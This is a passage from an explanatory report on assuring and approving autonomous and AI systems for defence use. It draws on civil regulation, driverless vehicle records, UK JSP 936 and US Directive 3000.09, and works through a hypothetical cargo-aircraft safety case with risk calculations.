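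ONR found no fundamental reason either idea would be incompatible with existing regulation, though it stressed that this was not a formal position and that much depends on the detailed design. It also summarised research from April 2026 that found no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. ONR now sees signs that well-designed surrounding equipment could make some such systems safe enough. The nuclear operator would remain legally accountable even if a contractor supplied the AI.

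Some of that research came from Adelard, a British safety consultancy. Its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates the risk of an AI system by how badly its failure would affect safety and how easily people or monitors would notice. A failure with a significant effect on safety is a medium risk if it is obvious and a high risk if the system's output is plausible but wrong. For the cargo aircraft, an undetected soldier in a clear camera picture would be harder to notice than a blank picture.

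Adelard leaves the frequency of failure out of this rating because it may be too hard to determine, but a British duty holder needs a frequency to use the military risk grid. Adelard advises starting with systems that have limited control before attempting full autonomy, and thinks AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical uses. In the companion report, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component and considers systems that keep learning in service probably impossible to assure in most cases.

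### Guidance on industrial control systems

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on using AI in the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, dams and traffic systems. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine come from seven countries. Its firmest advice is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because such models can invent plausible but false information.

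The guidance is less strict about other machine learning. Companies already use it to predict when equipment will need repair or to spot unusual readings. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes regulators and companies studying a similar use, detecting anomalies in live data from nuclear plants. A person can check most such warnings before acting on them.

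CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Requiring a person's involvement therefore helps most with slow processes. For example, an operator has time to think if a reservoir takes six hours to overflow, but may not if the problem is in a power grid.

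Manual control works as a backup only if operators still know how to use it. CISA warns that relying on AI may erode their skills. Operators who haven't run the pumps by hand for five years may not be able to relearn in time when the AI fails. Helicopter pilots kept in reserve would lose their skills in the same way if they never flew.

Another recommendation is to send data from the control network to the AI without giving the AI a permanent route back in. An attacker who took over the AI could then give operators bad advice, but would have no permanent route through which to open a valve.

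### The European rules

The EU AI Act treats certain AI systems as high-risk, including those used as "safety components" in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, it requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them, where relevant with built-in limits that the AI cannot override. It also requires documentation, monitoring in service and incident reports. It does not ban full automation. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

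These requirements do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced the law's adoption on 29 June 2026, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the new date for critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

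Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before the December 2027 date are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A private gas company could therefore install a system in November 2027 and avoid the requirements indefinitely, provided it never substantially modified the system. This gives the company an incentive to buy early and avoid making improvements.

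The amendment also narrows the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only to improve efficiency or convenience. AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is still covered. The turbine maintenance program shows that the two may be hard to tell apart. It is meant to improve efficiency, but its mistakes could put extra strain on a reactor's protection system. Its owner might not discover this without a hazard analysis, which is much of what the rules would require.

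### Driverless metros and mining trucks

Driverless metros have the longest record. The public transport association UITP counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities in 2018, and some had been running since the 1980s. The trains are mostly automated rather than autonomous, because they follow fixed rules on a closed track.

In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off backwards from a terminus and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had stopped the command to change direction from reaching the motors. The accident resembles the one at Lohatla, where investigators blamed a mechanical part for a gun's movement.

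Driverless lines are difficult to compare with others because they tend to be newer and often have doors along the platform edge. Paris finished converting its Line 1 to driverless trains by the end of 2012 and fitted platform doors as part of the conversion. If deaths on the track fell afterwards, the doors would probably account for most of the decrease. A useful comparison would be between deaths per billion passenger journeys on driverless lines and on lines with both drivers and platform doors.

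Mining companies have used autonomous trucks since 2008. In January 2018, Rio Tinto reported that its autonomous trucks had moved a billion tonnes of material with no injuries attributed to them. This is encouraging, but tonnage is a poor measure of exposure because it includes material hauled where no people are nearby. The hours that trucks spend near people would be more informative. Rio Tinto's statement also gave no injury rate for comparable trucks with drivers.

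The main danger may come from mixing autonomous and ordinary vehicles. In 2014, at a different Western Australian mine, an autonomous truck turned across the path of a water truck driven by a person, and the two collided. The autonomous truck was following its assigned route, but the other driver did not expect the turn. Similarly, a lorry driver at the base who knows where the helicopter always lands might not realise that the new aircraft has picked a site behind the lorry.

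### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are more like the cargo aircraft, because they use learned software among people who have not agreed to take part. They also offer the best comparison with human performance. In a 2025 study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, mostly employees of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers in the same cities. Over 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

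Modest flaws in the comparison would be unlikely to account for reductions this large. However, the figure for serious crashes is based on only a few events, and the study provides little evidence about deaths alone. At the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, an average human driver would have a 54% chance of covering the distance in the study without a death. By September 2025 Waymo had recorded 127 million miles, a distance over which that chance falls to 25%.

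A low average crash rate can also hide a specific dangerous behaviour. In late 2025, the Austin school district recorded about 20 occasions on which Waymo cars illegally passed stopped school buses. Waymo recalled the software. As with identical cargo aircraft, every car running the same program could make the same mistake. These illegal passes barely change the number of crashes per million miles, but a child crossing the road would be in real danger.

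In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions but very dangerous when someone is under the car.

### What carries over to defence

The civil practice of keeping safety protection separate from learned software suits defence well wherever a simple measurement can detect the danger. A geofence that keeps a landing aircraft away from a road works much like a pressure switch on a boiler. The duty holder could also count how often the geofence intervenes to check whether the landing software is getting worse.

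The nuclear regulators also warn against moving a fire-detection program from one building to a more important room without considering the new conditions. A duty holder should be at least as careful when the cargo aircraft moves to a base with different crates, vehicles and weather.

Falling back to a conventional system is harder in the air. A waterworks can switch off its AI and let ordinary automation run the pumps, but the cargo aircraft can't take on a crew mid-flight, so any backup has to be aboard at takeoff. Following the advice to keep a person involved also requires a working radio link, which an enemy may jam.

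Civil safety records are the evidence that transfers least well to defence. Road users sometimes behave badly, but they rarely study a driverless car's software to make it crash. Waymo's record would be a poor guide to the safety of cars whose opponents painted false road markings every night. Hackers and saboteurs also attack infrastructure, so a power company should be wary of safety records from years with few attacks.

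Defence also has much less operating experience. If Waymo's average journey is five miles, its 56.7 million miles represent more than 11 million journeys, and the base would need over 22,000 years to make as many landings. A fleet of cargo aircraft flying routine deliveries in peacetime could build a useful record much sooner, but an air-defence missile or an attack drone could not, because the conditions in which its performance matters most occur only in war.

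## The decision to field

After the hazard analysis, the trials and the design of the geofence, somebody has to approve, restrict or refuse the cargo aircraft. In Britain, aviation regulations determine which duty holder owns each risk to life, as they would for a helicopter. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, requires a separate approval for projects that use AI. The policy leaves risk management to existing rules, so a project can gain this approval and still pose a risk that no duty holder should accept.

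### How JSP 936 reaches a decision

A team begins with an "ethical risk assessment", which covers physical harm as well as unfairness. The team assesses impact and likelihood together, and the resulting rating determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the Ministry's top officials, or exceptionally ministers |
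| Major | A body that oversees all of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The command or organisation that runs the project |

The rating is based on residual risk and assumes that every control works as intended. This can understate the risk when the controls are new. An untested geofence, for example, could lower the cargo aircraft's rating from severe to moderate, which would move the decision from a top official to a single command.

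The team must also analyse the hazards that the AI introduces, including failures in its training data, and report any new hazards to the people responsible for the safety of the whole aircraft. For example, if the training pictures include few children, those people might decide that putting up a higher fence would be quicker than improving the network.

The demonstrations inside and outside the operational design domain come next, and they have different standards. Inside the domain, the cargo aircraft has to deliver its load. If fog takes it outside the domain halfway through a flight, it only has to detect the change and divert safely. If an enemy might push a system outside its domain, the evidence must cover that too. *White paper* (2026), which discusses the transfer of civilian research to defence, warns that real conditions can differ from field tests and undermine a safety argument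 based on testing alone.

Monitoring continues in service. If the aircraft behaves outside acceptable limits, operators must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

The policy also says that teams must not adopt AI where uncertainty about the assurance itself presents too much risk. Vague requirements, lost traceability, excessive complexity and behaviour that changes over time can all make the assurance unreliable. Teams may therefore have to reject an aircraft that nobody has seen do anything dangerous. For example, if the landing software retrained itself every night, a trial of 299 clean landings would have tested only versions that had since been replaced.

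The policy doesn't define "too much", and leaves risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate. It also lets a team "tailor" requirements it can't meet, provided it assesses and manages the extra risk. A team under pressure could present a reason not to field the system as a reason to tailor a requirement, so the duty holder should ask to see every requirement the team has tailored.

### How far Britain has got

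Version 1.1 of JSP 936, dated November 2024, still appears to be current, although its two-year review is now due. The second part, which contains the method for rating ethical risk, is not generally public, so outsiders can't check how a team would rate the cargo aircraft. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a newer handbook from the Defence AI Centre that indicates how the Ministry expects suppliers to design AI and provide evidence for it.

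The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) calls the Ministry's use of responsible AI practices "formative". Seventeen defence organisations have each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI, who makes sure that suitable procedures exist and submits an annual statement. These officers do not test or certify systems, so a duty holder should not treat their statements as evidence that an aircraft is safe.

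Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas of difficulty in applying the policy, including whether the evidence and argument are adequate. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports their conclusion that the policy needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills to work. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), which recommends redesigning contracts, recent reforms have made buying faster without necessarily addressing what is unusual about AI. Contract terms matter for monitoring because a base that has bought only the aircraft may have no right to the data it needs to investigate a missed soldier.

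The rules are also incomplete for some types of vehicle. In September 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026) reported that the Ministry and its maritime regulator were still working out how to regulate and classify uncrewed boats. Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and more transparency to accompany this investment. JSP 936 already makes testing compulsory inside the Ministry, but it sets no minimum amount of testing and no duty to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the requirement makes.

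### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules on autonomy, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), exclude unarmed platforms. An American version of the cargo aircraft would therefore go through the ordinary process for accepting risk under MIL-STD-882E.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development and again before fielding, from three senior officials at each stage. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

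Before development, reviewers check that the weapon's design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended. Operators must also understand its limits, and someone must be monitoring for changes in how and where forces use it. A weapon that has passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change substantially.

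The directive sets no maximum failure rate, though it requires the under secretary for research to oversee work on minimum thresholds. It calls for programmes to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. Like MIL-STD-882E, it is less demanding on this point than Britain's ALARP test.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.
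- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against objects such as missiles when attacks are very fast or numerous.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects.

A Patriot battery defending a base in automatic mode would probably be exempt, although Patriots killed three friendly aircrew in 2003. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended targets, and the software had misclassified the aircraft as the missiles it was meant to attack.

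The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

Little evidence shows how strict the senior review is in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it (Breaking Defense, 2023). In January 2023 an official refused to tell campaigners whether any weapon had undergone it (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Either few weapons met the criteria or programmes had found a way around the review.

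*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that neither the directive nor British guidance explains how its principles apply to weapons that adapt. The directive does require new tests after software changes, but it does not say how far a weapon that learns in service may change before the next test.

### Legal weapons review

Lawyers review new weapons separately. They ask, for example, whether forces can aim the weapon at a particular military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol, including Britain, to carry out such reviews. The United States has not joined, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed review before fielding.

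A lawful weapon may still be too dangerous to field. Suppose a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank once in 500 attacks. It might pass a legal review, since every weapon sometimes hits the wrong thing, but a duty holder would still have to decide whether to launch it in farmland at harvest time. Lawyers also need test results, because they can't judge whether a weapon distinguishes tanks from tractors without knowing how often it fails.

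The cargo aircraft carries no weapon and needs no weapons review. Under JSP 936, its team must still take legal advice from the start.

### American changes in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's 2025 cuts to its operational testing office also affect Directive 3000.09. The directive relies on that office to set realistic test standards for autonomous weapons and to decide what data programmes collect after fielding.

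In a memo issued on 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The task force's legal adviser now passes completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel. An earlier version of the memo gave this role to a deputy general counsel, who would also have helped coordinate a fielding review. This change does not show that the Pentagon has dropped either the legal review or the fielding review.

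Recording delays could be useful, because the harm they cause is otherwise easy to overlook. But the reported instructions don't require a similar record of approvals that turn out badly. Suppose an official is asked to approve a jammer that might bring a drone down on a car park. Only a refusal would be reported to the task force, so the official has a small but constant incentive to approve.

Many counter-drone weapons that defend bases would be exempt from the senior review anyway, because an operator supervises them and they attack objects rather than people. The memo will therefore probably affect ordinary approvals most.

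Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should reach an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Its mission includes rapidly building affordable uncrewed forces. Creating it requires legislation, and the Pentagon plans to consult Congress by the end of December 2026 on its powers to buy equipment. According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

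A single command could make responsibility clearer, but it could also weaken a check on the buyer. In American practice, a representative of the users is expected to agree before a buyer accepts a high or serious risk. If one command both buys the drones and represents their users, the buyer and that representative may answer to the same general.

### Must it only be as safe as what it replaces?

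JSP 936 lets a team argue that an AI system poses no greater risk than the technology or human decision it replaces. This argument is attractive at the base, where the helicopter kills an average of 0.2 crew a year. Refusing a safer aircraft because it isn't perfect would keep the crew in greater danger.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that engineers should judge AI against the same risk thresholds as other safety-critical technology, not against human performance, because AI fails in ways that are unpredictably different from human failures. For example, a neural network with a better average record than a careful pilot might suddenly mistake a yellow raincoat for grass, which the pilot wouldn't do.

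That is a good reason not to rely on the average, but the comparison still matters because the duty holder has to choose between two aircraft, and refusing one means continuing to fly the other. They should compare the risk to each group of people separately. Suppose the helicopter causes an average of 0.23 deaths a year: 0.2 among crew, 0.02 among the ground party and 0.01 among drivers. If its replacement cut the total to 0.05, but all the remaining deaths were among drivers, the drivers' risk would rise fivefold.

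Being as safe as the helicopter is also not enough to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An aircraft twice as safe as the helicopter still needs a £10 bracket if the bracket would remove another danger.

Proving equivalence can also take a long time. If the helicopter kills a driver once in 100 years and one unsafe landing in 20 would kill somebody on the road, the cargo aircraft is as safe as the helicopter only if no more than 1 in 2,500 of its landings is unsafe. Showing this with 95% confidence would require 7,488 landings with none unsafe, which would take about 15 years at the base. A team that claims equivalence after a few months must be relying on evidence other than landing trials, such as a tested boundary, and should say so.

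### Does urgent need justify more risk?

Both countries allow for urgency. Britain's scale of tolerability permits very high risks in exceptional circumstances, and the American waiver exists for urgent military need. The best argument for these exceptions is that people can die because of a delay.

At a hypothetical besieged outpost supplied by lorry, an average of one driver dies each month. Cargo aircraft could replace the lorries, but an average of 72 drivers would die during a six-year trial of the aircraft, and six during a six-month trial. In peacetime, keeping a crewed helicopter in service for six years while testers finished their test landings would result in an average of 1.2 crew deaths.

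Nobody appears to have published figures for actual deaths caused by late approval of autonomous systems. Decision-makers therefore have to estimate them, and someone who wants the aircraft could choose a high estimate. *Laying the Groundwork* warns that poor assurance can put a system into use too soon or too late.

Urgency makes the benefit larger, but it does not make the aircraft safer or reveal how dangerous it is. It usually justifies a shorter trial rather than none. At the outpost, 29 clean landings would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 landing in 10 is unsafe. If the aircraft made 500 landings a year and one unsafe landing in 20 killed someone, the sum would be:

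500 × 1/10 = 50 unsafe landings a year, at most

50 × 1/20 = 2.5 deaths a year, at most

The lorries kill 12 people a year. A few days of flying would therefore be enough to show that the aircraft is probably safer, if the trial resembles conditions at the outpost, including enemy jamming. Most of the remaining trial could take place in service.

The same evidence would not justify flights beside the public road in peacetime. The soldiers at the outpost are accepting a risk that replaces a greater one, whereas drivers on the road would be exposed to a risk for almost no benefit. An urgent approval needs an expiry date, or the base may still be using it years after the siege ends.

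### Are arms-race claims eroding risk thresholds?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that claims of an AI arms race with China are weakening established safety standards. They compare today's AI with nuclear power during the Cold War, when the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr helped develop the first methods of analysing nuclear power's risks. Starr worked during an actual arms race and supported the use of atomic bombs against Japan, but he still thought that technical experts should only measure risks and that democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept.

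Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 1 death per 10,000 people a year. No society has agreed a comparable limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own standards, which they justify by the supposed need to stay ahead of China. They also accuse these groups of weakening the meaning of terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming". Weak models could then enter military service, where an enemy could exploit their flaws, so the rush to stay ahead might harm national security instead of protecting it.

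To decide whether to field the cargo aircraft, decision-makers need to know both the total risk and the risk to the person most exposed, so a single limit per person is not enough. Suppose the aircraft might kill one member of the public every four years, and 5,000 people regularly use the road. If they share the risk equally, each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being killed each year, which is within Starr's limit. But if a flower seller beside the fence bears a tenth of the risk, the seller's chance is 1 in 40 each year, or 250 times the limit.

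The argument has gaps. Starr's limit was for civilian power stations, and governments accepted other nuclear risks more readily when they tested weapons in the open air. Much of the paper concerns foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems), which raise harder problems than a detector that looks for people on a landing pad. Above all, neither the British risk grid nor the American severity categories became more permissive in 2025 or 2026.

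However, weaker testing can let unsafe systems through even if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the limit is 1 unsafe landing in 1,000, and an aircraft lands unsafely 1 time in 200. The aircraft would have almost no chance of completing the full trial of 2,995 landings without a failure. If managers cut the trial to 299 landings to save time, the aircraft would have a 22% chance of passing. The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office make this kind of failure more plausible, though nobody has shown that an unsafe autonomous weapon has reached service because of them.

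Supporters of faster adoption can reply that a military that falls behind will lose soldiers whom better equipment would have saved. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) argues that the Pentagon must field AI faster to stay competitive, but proposes to save time mainly by making requirements clear and consistent. If a team learns on its first day, rather than a month before delivery, that it needs 299 staged landings with a hidden dummy, it has time to plan them. Clear requirements can therefore prevent some of the delay without raising the permitted risk.

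### The cargo aircraft's safety case

Suppose the team at the base has finished its analysis and trials, with the invented results below. Under the proposed restriction, the aircraft would land only on a new pad, built 300 metres farther from the road at a cost of £60,000. Everyone on the ground would wait behind a barrier until the rotors stopped.

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
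| Unsafe landings are rare | 299 clean landings, so fewer than 1 in 100 are unsafe | Trials covered only daylight, dry weather and light wind |
| The aircraft breaks off if someone is hidden on the pad | 299 successful tests with a dummy behind a crate, so it misses fewer than 1 in 100 | Testers used crates no taller than one metre |
| A separate boundary keeps the aircraft off the road | 299 failed attempts to make it cross, so the boundary fails fewer than 1 time in 100 | A false position could mislead it, so radio beacons check the satellite receiver |
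| The aircraft won't lose power | A fault tree that predicts a total loss about once in 2,000 years | Both batteries share one connector |
| The remote pilot catches bad choices | The pilot caught 60% of errors planted in a simulator | The pilot caught fewer in hard scenes |

The duty holder can now estimate the risk to drivers. The calculation excludes any reduction in risk from the remote pilot, whose performance is the hardest to predict. It assumes that one in 20 unsafe landings would kill a member of the public if nothing stopped the aircraft.

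500 × 1/100 = 5 unsafe landings a year, at most

5 × 1/20 = 0.25 deaths a year without the boundary, at most

0.25 × 1/100 = 0.0025 deaths a year with it, or one in 400 years

The last step combines two bounds that each have 95% confidence, so the team can be only about 90% confident that both hold. It also assumes that the landing software and the boundary fail independently. Without the beacons, one false position could cause both to fail.

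The remaining danger to the ground party is that someone is on the pad by mistake. If a soldier is crouching behind a crate in 1 of every 1,000 landings, and the aircraft fails to detect the soldier in fewer than 1 in 100 of those cases, it lands on a soldier no more than once in 200 years.

### Refuse, restrict or approve

The table compares the average number of deaths a year under each option. The helicopter's figures are estimates from an invented record, while the cargo aircraft's are upper bounds from its trials.

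| Option | Crew | Ground party | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse, and keep the helicopter | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Field the aircraft away from the road | 0 | Up to 0.005 | Up to 0.0025 |
| Allow full use, including beside the road | 0 | Up to 0.005 | Up to 0.25 |

The duty holder should field the aircraft away from the road. The evidence suggests that the restricted aircraft would be safer for every group, and refusal would leave the crew exposed to the largest known risk in the table. Nobody can trace the detector's inner workings. That might justify refusal under JSP 936 if drivers' lives depended on the detector alone, but the new pad and the boundary also protect drivers.

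Full use might turn out to be safe, but the trial can't rule out up to 0.25 deaths a year, or one every four years. The full-use figure includes no reduction for the boundary, because the boundary gives less protection beside the road. A broken rotor blade could hit a car there while the aircraft was still on the right side of the fence.

The new pad is also easy to justify under the ALARP test. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, cutting expected deaths from 0.25 to 0.0025 a year is worth £495,000 a year. Even if the aircraft were a hundred times safer than its trial could show, the benefit over twenty years would be about £99,000, against a cost of £60,000. Once the pad exists, landing beside the road saves only a short drive with each load, which doesn't justify the extra risk to the public.

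On the aviation grid, the death of a driver once in 400 years is catastrophic but improbable, which makes it a medium risk. An operating duty holder would normally own a medium risk. However, a pilotless aircraft that killed a driver would probably cause a political row, so this is a risk of potential societal concern, and the senior duty holder should own it and inform the Secretary of State before accepting it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *RA1210 Issue 9* also calls for the head of the Defence Safety Authority to be told when a risk goes up to the senior duty holder. The operating duty holder would own the aircraft's safety case, and the delivery duty holder would own the low risk to the ground party.

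### Conditions and changes that reopen the decision

The approval should last for one year and cover only the system that the team tested.

| Condition | Change that reopens the decision |
|---|---|
| Landings only at the new pad | A request to land elsewhere or move to another base |
| Daylight, dry weather and light wind | A request to fly at night, in rain or in stronger wind |
| Crates no taller than one metre | Any taller crate |
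| The tested version of the landing software and boundary | Any update that could affect either |
| No more than 500 landings a year | A plan for more flights |
| A working boundary, with beacons that agree with the receiver | Suspected jamming, or repeated disagreement of more than 5 metres |
| Mast camera, barrier, and a remote pilot free to cancel | The loss of any one of them |

Some of these changes may look trivial to the people making them. If taller crates hid a soldier in 1 of every 50 landings, the bound for the ground party would rise from one death in 200 years to one in 10 years. The store manager who orders the crates therefore needs to know about the limit, despite having no role in flying.

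A rise to 2,000 landings a year would quadruple the bound for drivers to one death in 100 years, the same as the helicopter's. The risk might still be tolerable, but the senior duty holder should decide whether to accept it, because nobody has asked them to yet.

The base should also count how often the boundary intervenes. The calculation allows for five unsafe landings a year. If the boundary intervened five times a year on average, there would be only about a 1.4% chance of 11 or more interventions in a single year. The base should therefore ground the aircraft after 11 interventions in a year until engineers know why there were so many, even if the boundary worked every time. It should ground the aircraft immediately after one landing within 15 metres of a person.

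Good results can also reopen the decision. After a year without an unsafe landing, the team would have 799 safe landings, enough to show that fewer than 1 in 266 are unsafe. The duty holder might then consider allowing flights in stronger wind, after separate trials in that wind. Relaxing one condition at a time makes it easier to find the cause if something goes wrong. Spayne and colleagues' model of interim accreditation also starts with provisional approval, but here the number of landings and the permitted conditions are explicit.

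If war reached the base, the duty holder would need to decide again. Deliveries might become far more valuable, and soldiers might close the road to the public, which would remove the main objection to landing beside it. But an enemy might jam the receiver, and none of the 299 landings took place under jamming.
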